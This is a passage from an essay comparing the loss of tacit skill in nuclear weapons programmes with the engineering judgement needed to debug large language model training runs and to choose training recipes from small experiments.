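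Related skills also survive outside weapons programmes, especially in civil nuclear power, so a country could give up its weapons and keep many people with relevant experience. Every well-documented programme wanted a sophisticated arsenal, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that a crude weapon would take much less skill. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, in Nautilus, describes an experiment in which Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified information. They succeeded, but only on paper. The result suggests that written sources can take capable people a long way with the theory, but it does not show how they would have coped with manufacturing, where most of the later programmes had trouble.

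The historian Michael Aaron Dennis reviewed much the same record for an American intelligence journal in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. He concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". A programme without it will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but a determined country with enough resources will be hard to stop. Dennis sees practical value in the delay because it gives other governments time to act. He relies heavily on MacKenzie and Spinardi for the history, so his paper is better read as an assessment of their evidence than as independent evidence.

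Dennis adds that the delay can shrink as a technology matures. Early users of PCR, a method of copying DNA, depended on one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine and learn to operate it. But Iraq bought a great deal of modern equipment for its nuclear programme and still had no weapon by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi partly blame a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid had disabled Iraq's reactor in 1981.

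### Does the skill decay?

All this evidence concerns how slowly skill spreads to people who lack it. Uninvention also requires that people who already have the skill lose it through disuse, and slow spread does not imply that they will. A skill that takes ten years to learn can last indefinitely if each generation trains the next, and a lapsed skill may come back quickly if the records are good and related work has continued.

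The three-year pause in testing that began in 1958 gives an early hint that unused skill decays. Older laboratory staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust the computer programs more during the pause, especially as senior colleagues left. One recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left." When testing resumed, a test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on their weapons. Three years is too short to lose a generation of designers, and these are recollections from decades later. But if these accounts are right, the laboratories first lost their sense of when to doubt a program, and a team is unlikely to notice that it has lost this.

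A much longer pause began in 1992, when the United States last tested a nuclear weapon. A designer who was 30 at the time is now about 64. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes how the government tried to keep the ability to test. From 1993 it required the laboratories to be able to test again within 24 to 36 months. They kept staff at the test site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired people to call on. A 2021 study from Johns Hopkins University nevertheless concluded that the country would struggle to meet these deadlines, because the test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded, and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. The study quoted John C. Hopkins, a retired associate director at Los Alamos, who said that testing would "have to be reinvented, not simply resumed".

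MacKenzie and Spinardi had predicted almost exactly this. However, a John Hopkins also appears among the Los Alamos staff they interviewed in 1991, so his view and theirs may not be independent. The study is also about running a test, a field operation that by one count needs 15 specialities, and offers less evidence about whether designers have lost their judgement. It is hard to tell how much of the problem comes from missing people and how much from broken equipment.

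In manufacturing, too, it is unclear how much of the delay comes from lost skill. After the Rocky Flats plant closed around the end of the Cold War, officials estimated that it would take at least 12 years to re-establish its work elsewhere. More than 30 years later, *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) describes a government still pushing to speed up production of pits, the plutonium cores of weapons. Safety violations, clean-up costs and weak political interest held up the American weapons complex for much of the 1990s, so lost skill can explain at most part of the delay.

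Ritchie distinguishes between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people stop using a technology, but the materials, skills and institutions remain, and restarting can be straightforward. In strong decline, these have gone or no longer work together. His evidence suggests that a country can plan for weak decline but drift towards strong decline, even while paying to prevent it.

### Simulation and repair

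The United States responded to the decay of design skill with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which invested heavily in computer simulation and in experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The argument for it is that designers can keep working on real problems, and so keep training successors, without nuclear explosions. They can also check new simulation programs against the results of past tests, as the laboratories did before the ban. Each year the government has to certify that the existing weapons are safe and reliable.

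Old test results are only a partial check. A designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a test measures the combined result of many processes, so several different models may fit it and some may be badly wrong in other circumstances. Weapons change as they age, which can create such circumstances. In 1993 one participant in a Los Alamos discussion feared that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons". The annual certificates can't show whether designers' judgement is still sound, because they depend on that judgement.

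It is unclear whether the United States will resume explosive nuclear tests. In late 2025 President Trump ordered testing to start "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the order might not refer to explosions, and that later official statements did not clear this up. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) interviewed experts who expected other countries to respond to any full American tests with their own and use them to catch up. Their worry makes sense only if those countries can still learn something from tests that they cannot easily learn in other ways.

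Benjamin Sims, a researcher at Los Alamos, objects to the idea that this kind of knowledge decays. In his view, people remake it through their working relationships rather than handing down a fixed stock that is gradually lost, so it changes even when nothing has gone wrong. Ritchie reports a later study by Sims and Christopher Henke, which describes stockpile stewardship as "repair". The laboratories rebuilt their equipment, found a new way to explain their purpose, and reorganised the way they produced knowledge around simulation. On this view, counting the retired designers would be the wrong way to measure loss, because a laboratory could lose the ability while keeping all its experts if they stopped working together. It might also develop a different but adequate skill after losing them.

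The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. MacKenzie and Spinardi also treat judgement as partly communal, and they expected that people who re-created a lost skill might end up with a different one. Sims and Henke also stress how much money and effort the repair took. Both accounts imply that the ability fades if nobody works to maintain it, but Sims gives more reason to think that an active laboratory can maintain it without the original kind of practice.

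### Where the comparison with model training is weak

People who train AI models get feedback much faster than weapons designers did. Even before 1992, weapons designers could test only a few of their ideas, and the explosion destroyed any instrument close to it. Someone training a language model sees the loss at every step, can finish a small experiment in hours, and usually waits weeks or months for a large run. A newcomer can therefore make many mistakes cheaply in a year. As a result, the skill should spread faster than skill in weapons design, and recover faster after a pause. The advantage is smallest for the largest runs, which few organisations can afford to repeat.

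A trained model also differs from a nuclear weapon in being a file that can be copied. Someone has to manufacture every weapon, no two are quite identical, and all of them age. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that copying a computer program is much easier than writing one. Uninvention could therefore affect only the ability to make new models. If everyone who knew how to train a frontier model retired tomorrow, the existing ones would go on working wherever somebody had a copy and suitable chips.

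The time a new AI laboratory takes to reach its first success is a poor measure of its skill, because it also depends on money and chips, just as the time to a first nuclear test depended on the supply of material. The large amount of ordinary machine-learning work is AI's counterpart to civil nuclear power. If an international agreement stopped frontier training and monitored the researchers, many people would probably still train smaller models and keep most of the component skills in use. The skills most likely to fade would be those needed only at the largest scale.

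## Finding out why a training run is going wrong

Engineers can see the loss at every step, so they usually learn quickly that something is wrong with a training run. Finding out why can take days, because very different faults produce the same few symptoms. Meanwhile, thousands of chips sit idle or keep training a model that the team may have to throw away. Finding the fault resembles Polanyi's example of medical diagnosis.

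### Symptoms and possible causes

The table lists the main symptoms, with some causes of each and an inexpensive first check.

| What the operator sees | Some possible causes | A cheap first check |
|---|---|---|
| A process stops with an error message | Failed chip, memory fault, mistake in the settings | Restart on a spare machine and see whether the error returns |
| Training stops advancing, with no error | Network fault, or processes waiting for one another | Find the process that the others are waiting for |
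| Each step takes longer | One slow chip, storage, the program that loads the data, heat | Compare step times across machines and times of day |
| The loss jumps or becomes infinite | Bad data, too high a learning rate, numbers too large for their format, a faulty chip | Go back to a checkpoint from before the jump and run the same data again |
| The loss falls smoothly but too slowly | Software bug, lost precision, poor data or settings | Compare with an earlier or smaller model at the same point |

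Faults that produce a clear error message are the most common and the easiest to diagnose. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), engineers at the Chinese company behind TikTok separate these explicit failures from implicit ones, such as hangs, slowdowns and odd training curves, whose causes are "often elusive". *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance counted 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures over three months, so about one in seven was implicit.

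Even a clear error message can suggest the wrong cause. When one chip waits too long for another, Nvidia's communication library reports a timeout, and engineers naturally suspect the network. *Revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters* quotes a warning that the cause may instead be a deadlock, in which processes wait for one another forever.

A symptom can also have two causes at once. When Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, training kept slowing down. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of the company's own account, engineers moved the data to faster local drives, but the speed still dropped. The program that loaded the data was building an index that grew with the number of training steps, and switching to a different loader solved the problem.

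### The order of the checks

*Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) is a talk about training models at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It divides faults into transient ones, which go away on a retry, and systemic ones, which come back, but the two are hard to tell apart.

When the loss jumps halfway through a run, it makes sense to start with the easiest checks: whether anyone changed the code or the data mix shortly before, and whether any other measurement moved first. Engineers usually record the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the parameters. When Foreman's team tried to train a model with 80 billion parameters, the gradient norm became infinite one step before the loss did, while the loss still looked flat.

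The next check is to restart the run from an earlier checkpoint with the same data. If the run gets past the bad step, the most likely cause is a temporary hardware fault or a bug that depends on timing. If the jump comes back at the same step, the data, the settings and the software become more likely causes. A permanently faulty chip could also cause this, so the engineer may repeat the test on different machines.

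If the jump still happens on different machines, the engineer can try skipping the text that came just before it or lowering the learning rate. Neither test is conclusive, because an odd batch of text may cause a jump only when the learning rate is already too high. In that case, either change would remove the jump, but the engineer still wouldn't know its cause.

Engineers usually leave checks for silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong answers without reporting an error, until late because the checks are slow. ByteDance's engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines responsible for one such fault. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes similar trouble at Meta during training on about 32,000 chips. Of 678 unexpected interruptions, 37 involved bad numbers or silent corruption. The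 engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, but the investigations took several hours to several days.

In one of these cases, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly took on enormous values. The engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Meta then built a tool that repeats a short stretch of training on each server with every source of randomness removed, so any difference in the results reveals a faulty server. Anyone with the tool can now do much of this diagnosis.

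### Adding ten thousand ones

Numerical precision is probably the hardest of these causes for a newcomer to picture. Chips calculate faster with numbers stored in 16 bits than in 32, but the shorter numbers have fewer digits. The two common 16-bit formats are FP16, which has 11 significant binary digits, and BF16, which has eight but covers a wider range.

With p significant binary digits, the gap between neighbouring numbers from 2ᵏ up to 2ᵏ⁺¹ is

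gap = 2ᵏ⁻ᵖ⁺¹.

FP16 can therefore represent every whole number up to 2¹¹, or 2,048, but just above that it can represent only even numbers. Suppose a program adds 10,000 ones, one at a time, and keeps the running total in FP16. It counts correctly to 2,048. The next total should be 2,049, which is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050. The standard rule for ties chooses the neighbour whose last stored binary digit is zero, which here is 2,048. Every later addition is rounded back in the same way, so the program returns 2,048 instead of 10,000.

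In FP16 the total gets past 1,024, where the gap between representable numbers first reaches one, because the format can still represent 1,025. In BF16 the total stalls at 256, because the next number available is 258. The usual 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, so the total would not stall until 16,777,216.

Something similar can happen in training, when each chip calculates from its own share of the text how the parameters should change and the software adds up these results, called gradients. Gradients vary in size and sign, so the total doesn't simply stall, but small contributions can still be lost to rounding when the total is large. The remedy is to keep the total in 32 bits, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta did this.

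This fault is easy to fix once it has been explained, but much harder to find in a real run. The program gives no error message, and each addition follows the rules of the format. A test with 1,000 ones gives the right answer. So does a test with 10,000 if the program adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, because FP16 can represent every total along the way. The fault might therefore appear only on a larger cluster, or only after someone changes the order in which chips combine their results. The loss would probably still fall, but more slowly than it should, and an engineer might reasonably blame the data or the learning rate.

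*Pretraining parallelisms and failed runs*, a set of flashcards by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives this fault as the rumoured reason for trouble in training GPT-4. The cards also repeat rumours about Meta's Llama 4 and Google's Gemini 2 Pro, which send each token to a few specialised parts called experts. If the experts choose which tokens to take, or drop some when they are full, a later token can affect how the model processes an earlier one. During training, this gives the model a hint about the text it is supposed to predict, which it won't have in use. Such a leak would tend to make the training loss look better, so an operator watching for signs of trouble could easily miss it. These are only rumours, but the faults they describe are possible.

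### What happened in documented runs

The best-known early record is the logbook of OPT-175B, a model that Meta trained in late 2021 to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of all the company's notes on the model's development. The 114-page logbook records the work of the engineers on call. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run, gives the share of time spent on useful training as about 52 to 59 percent.

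*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the model of that name, reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months in a training run on 992 chips. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, set aside any that seemed faulty and resumed from a checkpoint. The engineers took more than 100 machines out of service in all, and they estimate that the run also restarted automatically more than 70 times.

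The loss also diverged repeatedly, meaning that it shot up and did not recover. The team could usually rescue the run by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, but deciding how far back to go was harder. Two other measurements tended to go wrong along with the loss: the size of the signals in the model's last layer, and the loss scale, a multiplier that keeps small gradients from vanishing in FP16 and that the software reduces when numbers overflow. The engineers chose restart points at which the loss scale was still at least one and after which the signals shrank.

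Zhang and colleagues also tried several things that helped only partly or not at all. Training stopped making progress when they switched to a simpler algorithm, so they switched back. Resetting the loss scale fixed some divergences but not others. They present the warning signs as a correlation, so they had learned to manage the problem without establishing its cause.

By 2024 Meta needed far less manual work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected. The most common causes were faulty chips (148), the chips' memory (72) and software bugs (54). Only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention, and the model was training more than 90 percent of the time.

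Per chip per day, Meta's engineers intervened manually well over a hundred times less often than the OPT team restarted its run, though the two counts don't measure quite the same thing. They also saw few jumps in the loss and never had to rescue the run from a divergence. Better automation clearly explains much of the improvement, but their report doesn't show how much came from the training recipe, the newer chips or the engineers' experience.

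Automation doesn't help much if nobody notices the fault. Hugging Face's engineers had trained SmolLM3 on one trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens before they concluded that it was doing worse than it should. The bug was that they had split each layer over several chips and given every chip the same random seed, when each needed its own. They had to restart the training from scratch. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* attributes the discovery of the bug to careful comparison of the model's progress.

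The bug may also have misled the engineers before the main run. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports that two newer training algorithms had often diverged at the three-billion-parameter scale. The engineers chose an older algorithm and later suspected that the bug had caused the divergence, but they never confirmed it.

### One cause or several?

OpenAI staff described a confusing fault in an April 2025 video about GPT-4.5, at the time the company's largest model. The run was crashing once every hundred or thousand steps, a rate that one of them called "very easy to dismiss" (quoted in *GPT-4.5*). The team had several unexplained problems and voted on the likely cause. The right answer got the fewest votes, according to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's notes on the video. It was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the public software library that most AI researchers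 use. OpenAI's code was using a path through the function that hardly anyone else used. Fixing the bug removed all the outstanding problems, even though their symptoms had seemed unrelated.

In another case at OpenAI, engineers made the opposite mistake. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes strange crashes in a service that searches data for ChatGPT. This was not a training run, but the paper explains the engineers' reasoning in unusual detail. They assumed that all the crashes had one cause and ruled out hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They spent days on a single crash without success.

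They then had ChatGPT write a program to classify every crash from the previous year. This immediately showed that one group of crashes came from a single bad machine and the other from an 18-year-old bug in a public library. The evidence from the bad machine had led the engineers to rule out the right explanation. Bronson compares the change of method to thinking like an epidemiologist instead of a doctor. Both teams were experienced but at first favoured the wrong explanation, so experience does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. It may help more in recognising that a small oddity deserves attention, and in knowing when to drop a theory and collect better data.

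### Is there a finite list of failures?

Patel has asked whether a laboratory that has learned how training fails can then expect smooth runs, or whether new failures keep appearing at each larger scale. The answer matters for newcomers because a finite list of failures could be written down and handed to them.

Smaller runs give some support to the idea of a finite list. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers models of up to 40 billion parameters, says that the team dealt with software bugs in preliminary tests and that hardware was the most common cause of interruptions after that. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an earlier 65-billion-parameter model, also called K2, trained on 480 chips. Its builders had hardware trouble almost every week. They kept four spare machines, swapped one in after each failure and resumed from the latest checkpoint. *Characterization of Large Language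 Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that a 123-billion-parameter run lost less work than one a month earlier, after the team improved its software and saved checkpoints more often.

Some numerical problems in training also have standard remedies. *Selected Experiment Reports*, from the open model-building project Marin, records that the model's raw scores for possible next tokens grew out of control late in one run. The team found that z-loss, a known penalty on large scores, reduced the problem.

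Meta's larger runs support both answers. Salpekar and colleagues report that calculation errors by chips, once the top cause of interruptions, had fallen to fourth because of earlier work on specific faults. Meta also has a tool that finds the server responsible for a hang. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs, it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. That is impressive, but the engineers already knew how to cause these faults, and the tool doesn't necessarily explain them.

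Over the same period, faults in the connections between devices inside each server went from negligible to the second most common cause of interruptions, with 122. Some of the storage failures came from a bug in the drives' own software. Meta had a different problem at about 100,000 chips, where a failure occurred every 18 minutes and restarting the whole run took up to ten minutes, which left only 44 percent of the time for training. The engineers knew how to restart a run, but at this scale they needed a new design in which most of the cluster keeps training while one part recovers.

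Scale can also expose faults that have been present for years. Bronson estimated that the old library bug had about a one in 100 million chance of causing a crash each time a program handled an error in a certain way. A busy server did this 10,000 times a second, so it would crash about once every three hours. Most other users of the library would probably never have noticed the bug.

New hardware and larger models cause new problems. Foreman's 80-billion-parameter model failed within 14 steps under three different training algorithms, which suggested a shared problem with BF16 at that model's width. The diagnosis is plausible but not certain, because the suggested fix of raising the learning rate more gradually and limiting the size of the gradients might also have helped if the settings were simply too aggressive. In the same talk, Foreman lists methods that carry over between sites, such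 as checking that a software update leaves a short test run exactly unchanged, and others that engineers have to retune for each machine.

A team can sometimes recover a run without a diagnosis. In May 2026 one of the Argonne runs stopped at step 37 with no error. After 30 minutes without output, a monitoring program killed the job, replaced one machine without determining whether it had caused the failure, and restarted. The run then continued to step 296, when its allotted time ran out. Restarting this way works well for faults that stop a run, but it can't help when the run continues and the model learns the wrong thing unnoticed.

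Training runs probably go wrong for a small number of broad reasons, but the individual faults seem to keep changing with scale, hardware and software. A newcomer training on similar chips at a scale others passed years ago should therefore meet mostly known problems, many of which standard software already handles. A team at the frontier can expect some new ones.

### What kind of tacit knowledge is this?

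Much of what these engineers learned was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. Someone could write down the order of checks, or that totals need 32 bits, that each chip needs its own random seed, or that a particular server gives wrong answers. As with the short leads in the TEA laser, the hard part was realising that these details mattered.

Somatic tacit knowledge, the kind held in bodily skill, plays little part in this work. The nearest equivalent is a trained eye for curves. In one video, an OpenAI engineer compared judging a run's health from noisy measurements to "reading tea leaves", and a member of the team thought that about half of the things that looked really bad turned out to be fine. Software can monitor the same curves, but someone has to decide what should set off an alarm.

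The collective part is a team's sense of which problems it can tolerate. OpenAI's engineers could have tolerated a crash every thousand steps, but one of them described tracking it down as a matter of discipline. Even with a written rule to investigate every unexplained oddity, staff would still have to judge which ones to pursue and when to stop the run, because half the alarms are harmless and investigating can leave an expensive cluster idle. New engineers probably learn this judgment mostly by being on call with experienced colleagues.

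## Judging from small experiments what to train at full scale

A training run can go smoothly and still waste much of its budget if the team chose a poor recipe, meaning the combination of architecture, data and settings. No team can afford to try every promising recipe at full size. Noam Shazeer helped invent the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. In *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, a February 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the two Google researchers, he calls the largest runs "N = 1 experiments".

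The team therefore has to choose its recipe from smaller runs. At Google, according to Dean, researchers try many ideas on small models, test the ones that work at medium size, take those that still work to larger experiments, and then add several of them to the final recipe together. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters* that, as a rule of thumb, experiments for a notable new model usually take two to four times as much compute as the final run.

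That would be enough for 2,000 to 4,000 trials, each using a thousandth of the final run's compute. Dean spoke of vetting 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale. Taken literally, that would use as much compute as 100 full runs. So even at Google, somebody has to decide which ideas to try, how large to make each trial, and whether to believe the result.

### When the worse recipe becomes the better one

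An invented example shows why a trial can mislead. A team compares two recipes, A and B. Let x be the compute of a run as a multiple of the compute in the trial. The reducible loss, which is the part of the loss above the floor that no amount of training removes, follows

A: 1.00 · x^(−0.050)

B: 1.05 · x^(−0.060).

In the trial, x is 1 and B is five percent worse. But B improves slightly faster with compute, so it catches up when x^0.010 = 1.05, which gives x = 1.05^100, or about 130.

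| Compute, as a multiple of the trial | Reducible loss, A | Reducible loss, B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 5.0% worse |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.915 | 2.6% worse |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.3% worse |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.694 | 2.0% better |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 4.2% better |

Loss falls so slowly with compute that a four percent gain matters a lot. To match B's result at 10,000 times the trial's compute, A would need about 2.4 times as much compute as B.

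A careful team would train both recipes at the trial's compute and at 10 times that, notice the gap shrinking, and extend the trend to predict where the two curves cross. If each measurement of the gap is wrong by only half a percentage point, in opposite directions, the predicted crossing could come as early as 44 times the trial's compute or as late as 1,900 times. For a final run at 1,000 times the trial's compute, the early figure favours B and the late one favours A. Another pair of runs at 100 times would narrow the range, but would use a fifth as much compute as the final run. Somebody has to decide whether the extra runs are worth that much compute, and any formula for deciding would need a guess about how likely the curves are to cross.

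### How much the benefit of an idea depends on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on real recipes. According to an earlier estimate, better methods had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of these changes increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

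They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a longer or larger run. Extending the curves to 2023 levels of compute gave a factor of about 350.

The other large gain came from a correction to scaling laws, formulas like the one the Olmo Hybrid team fitted. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised growing the model faster than the data as compute increased. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after their model. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small test models and partly to details such as which parameters to count. The two rules are about equally efficient in the range Kaplan tested, but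 the difference grows beyond it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 a developer following Kaplan's rule would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one following Chinchilla's.

On a logarithmic scale, these two changes together account for 88 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The changes still account for most of it if the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller. But the estimate itself extrapolates from small models, the largest with 29 million parameters, and the reliability of such extrapolation is in question. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better settings for the LSTM might change the result.

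Neither case is quite like recipes A and B. The Transformer was already ahead in small tests, so a developer who picked it on that basis would have been right, though they would probably have underestimated its advantage. Kaplan's rule looked fine in small tests but became worse at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do harm at small scale and help at large scale, but they do not demonstrate one. Such methods would be hard to find in the historical record, because a team that judged them by small trials would have dropped them. What researchers looked for could also have been biased. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they developed methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up compute.

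Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, shows a possible crossing. They trained small models with seven published recipes and seven public collections of text from 2019 to 2025. One newer recipe, NeoX, beat the GPT-2 recipe at most sizes but fell behind at the largest. The reversal could be real or could be noise in the test questions, since NeoX still had the lower loss on one set of unseen text. A team choosing between the two recipes for a much larger run would have to decide which measurement to trust.

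Patel and Han also argue that the benefit of strict data filtering may shrink or reverse at scale. A small model has little capacity, so it gains from training on only the best text. A large model can absorb poorer text, and strict filtering might leave so little that it has to train on the same documents dozens of times. They did not test this, but small experiments could plausibly mislead a team in this way about how strictly to filter, which is one of its most important choices.

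### Having an idea is cheaper than trusting it

Other evidence seems to show that small experiments are enough. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) identified 36 innovations used in pretraining Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2, or with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a fifty-thousandth of what K2's largest model later took.

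Nine of the 36 used a negligible amount of calculation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. A team can adopt these faster methods without worrying about how the model's quality will scale, although it may need many chips to test their speed.

For the rest, Barnett counts the compute used to introduce an idea but leaves out most of the compute needed to confirm that it worked. He points out that the published figures omit failed experiments and often the later work showing that an innovation still helped in larger models. His list also includes only ideas that succeeded. A researcher in 2017 could have come up with the Transformer using one machine, but would have needed far more compute to learn how large its advantage would become. Scher (2026) draws the same distinction in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, noting that validating ideas at scale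 takes enough compute to make the work easier to detect.

### Changing many things at once

The cautious way to choose a recipe is to change one thing at a time. With ten yes-or-no choices, this takes 11 runs but doesn't show how the choices affect one another. Testing every combination would take 1,024 runs. A team that can't do either has to change several things together and rely on experience to guess which combination will work. Researchers call this a "yolo run", after "you only live once".

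Yi Tay worked this way after leaving Google in 2023 to help start Reka, a company that trains language models. His *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup* describes how a large company might test ideas at 1 billion parameters, then at 8, 64 and 300 billion, keeping the best each time. Reka didn't have the compute for this, so it settled on the recipe for its 7-billion and 21-billion-parameter models after a very small number of short trials, changing many variables at once and relying on "gut feeling and instinct". Tay credits the intuition that he and many of his colleagues had built up in earlier jobs, which they used to rule out things not worth trying. In effect, they used experience in place of compute, though how far experience can replace compute is an empirical question.

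The results were good for a company of Reka's size. According to Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, an interview with Tay, Reka had about 20 employees, no more than five of them working on pretraining, when its largest model entered a well-known public ranking in seventh place. Google's Gemini, by comparison, had 950 co-authors. But Reka is a single case, described by one of the people who made the decisions, and start-ups whose gambles failed have less reason to write about them.

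Jason Wei, a former colleague of Tay's who moved to OpenAI, gave a similar account. In a post that Latent Space quotes, he wrote that he changes one thing at a time, "quite religiously". But he had seen colleagues get an ambitious new model to work on the first or second try, making choices that were not obvious to anyone else on the team. "I do not know how these researchers do it," he wrote. He tentatively credited long experience running experiments, a deep understanding of what matters in a language model, and perhaps some luck.

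If Wei is right that one bad setting can ruin a run, small differences in judgement have large effects. Someone who gets each of ten independent choices right 95 percent of the time gets all ten right about 60 percent of the time. At 80 percent per choice, the figure falls to 11 percent. But most mistakes are probably less serious. Dean remarked that neural networks tolerate so much noise that a team can set things up wrongly in many ways and still get a working model. If so, poor judgement would more often produce a slightly worse model than a failed one, and the people responsible might never learn of their mistakes.

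### Combining the work of many people

In a large laboratory the ideas come from many researchers, and the person who chooses the recipe may have invented none of them. Shazeer estimated offhand that improvements that had already looked good on their own fail to work well together "50% of the time". Dean's example was a better way of handling video that might interact badly with a change in how training updates the parameters.

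Gundlach and colleagues measured a milder version of this. Multiplying the separate gains from the changes they tested predicted that the combination would be 21.7 times as efficient as their LSTM, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. That was still a large improvement, but anyone who had budgeted a run by multiplying the individual results would have overestimated its efficiency nearly threefold.

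Patel and Han, by contrast, found little sign that the model recipe and the data interact. The separate effects of the two, added together, explained 88 percent of the variation in their test scores. This suggests that a team can choose its data largely independently of its architecture, at least in small models. But we can learn little from the experiment about how hard it is to assemble an architecture, because each of the seven recipes was a finished package whose developers had presumably already removed components that worked badly together.

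Lambert thinks this is where large organisations most often fail. In *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects that draws partly on private conversations with leaders at frontier laboratories, he writes that a company can do plenty of good research and still end up "not being able to put it together". Pretraining teams have only a few large runs a year in which to include improvements. A company can easily hire more people to collect data or build tests, but to Lambert it seems impossible to enlarge the group that makes the final decisions on architecture and data. He recommends keeping that group small, and in one room if possible.

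Part of this group's work is rejecting proposed additions to the model. Shazeer noted that every researcher wants to see their own invention in the model, while each addition makes the system slower and riskier. Lambert warns against including work just to give someone a contribution, and against leaders who impose a technical choice that the experiments do not support. Colleagues have to trust the judgment of someone who turns down an idea on the basis of a few noisy trials, so part of the skill depends on that person's reputation within the team. That part is closer to Collins's collective tacit knowledge than most of what an engineer does when diagnosing a fault.

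The group also has to decide how much risk to accept. For Llama 3, Meta chose a standard design over a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only part of the model, because it expected the standard design to be more stable in training. Interconnects' *OLMoE and the hidden simplicity in training better foundation models* reports that a mixture of experts reached the same quality with substantially less compute in Ai2's tests. Meta's choice may still have been sensible, since a small chance of losing a very expensive run can outweigh a likely saving. Small trials can estimate the saving, but they reveal much less about the chance of failure at a size nobody on the team has tried.

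### Can procedure replace judgement?

Many engineers would say the work is less mysterious than this suggests. In their view, a team needs patience and compute, but no special taste, to train each candidate at several sizes, fit a curve and pick the one with the lowest predicted loss. Several of the cases above support them. Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern Transformer scaled at almost the same rate with its main post-2017 improvements removed, so a small test would have ranked those improvements correctly. Patel and Han chose most of their learning rates by testing a few small models and fitting a formula. They did not need these tests for the 2025 recipe, because its developers had published suitable settings for small models.

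The case for relying on small experiments is strongest in post-training, where runs are cheap. Lambert reports that the team behind Tülu 3, Ai2's post-training recipe for Meta's Llama 3.1 models, did about 80 percent of its experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, 19 percent on one with 70 billion, and only a handful on the 405-billion-parameter version. The team evaluated about 1,000 saved models. Lambert says the results carried over to the larger models "extremely well", and he thinks two to four focused engineers could now apply the same approach, though the original work had more than 20 authors.

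Procedure is less reliable in pretraining. Kaplan's scaling laws were a systematic attempt to replace guesswork, but their recommendations were poor outside the range tested. Even the Olmo Hybrid team's close fit could be off by about one percent of the total loss, which is a larger share of the reducible loss. In the example above, the better recipe was ahead by only two percent of the reducible loss at 1,000 times the trial's compute, so an error of this size could easily hide the difference. A sweep also compares only the recipes that somebody thought to include, over a range of sizes that somebody chose.

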